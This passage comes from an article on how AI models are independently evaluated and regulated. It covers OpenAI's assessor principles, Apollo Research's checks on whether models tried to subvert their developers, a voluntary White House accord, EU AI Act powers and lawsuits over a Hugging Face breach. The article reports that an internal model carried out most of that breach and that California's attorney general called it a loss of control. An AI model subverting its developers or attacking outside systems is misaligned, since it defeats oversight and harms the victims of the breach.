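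Developers and evaluators have begun to propose common rules. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published seven principles in September, including giving a company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. The wait is sensible if the finding would help an attacker, but it also means the public learns of the problem later.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims and publish the results. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A precise claim makes it harder for a company to present a narrow test as general approval. But evaluators who check only the listed claims may miss dangers those claims don't cover.

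### What the law requires

Companies can mostly choose whether to admit evaluators and on what terms. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments partly fulfill that pledge. The accord is voluntary, so a company can withdraw or offer very limited access without breaking the law.

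Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. An audit required by law is harder for a company to cancel when it expects a bad result, though the audit's value still depends on what the auditors can see and who pays them.

The European Commission already has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

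But the Act's duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack. Regulators may therefore know least about models that only the developer's staff use.

Investigators can also demand evidence after something has gone wrong. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. In November, California sued the company, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI sets the terms for an embedded evaluator but can't do so for a lawsuit, so the case could reveal records that no assessor was allowed to publish.
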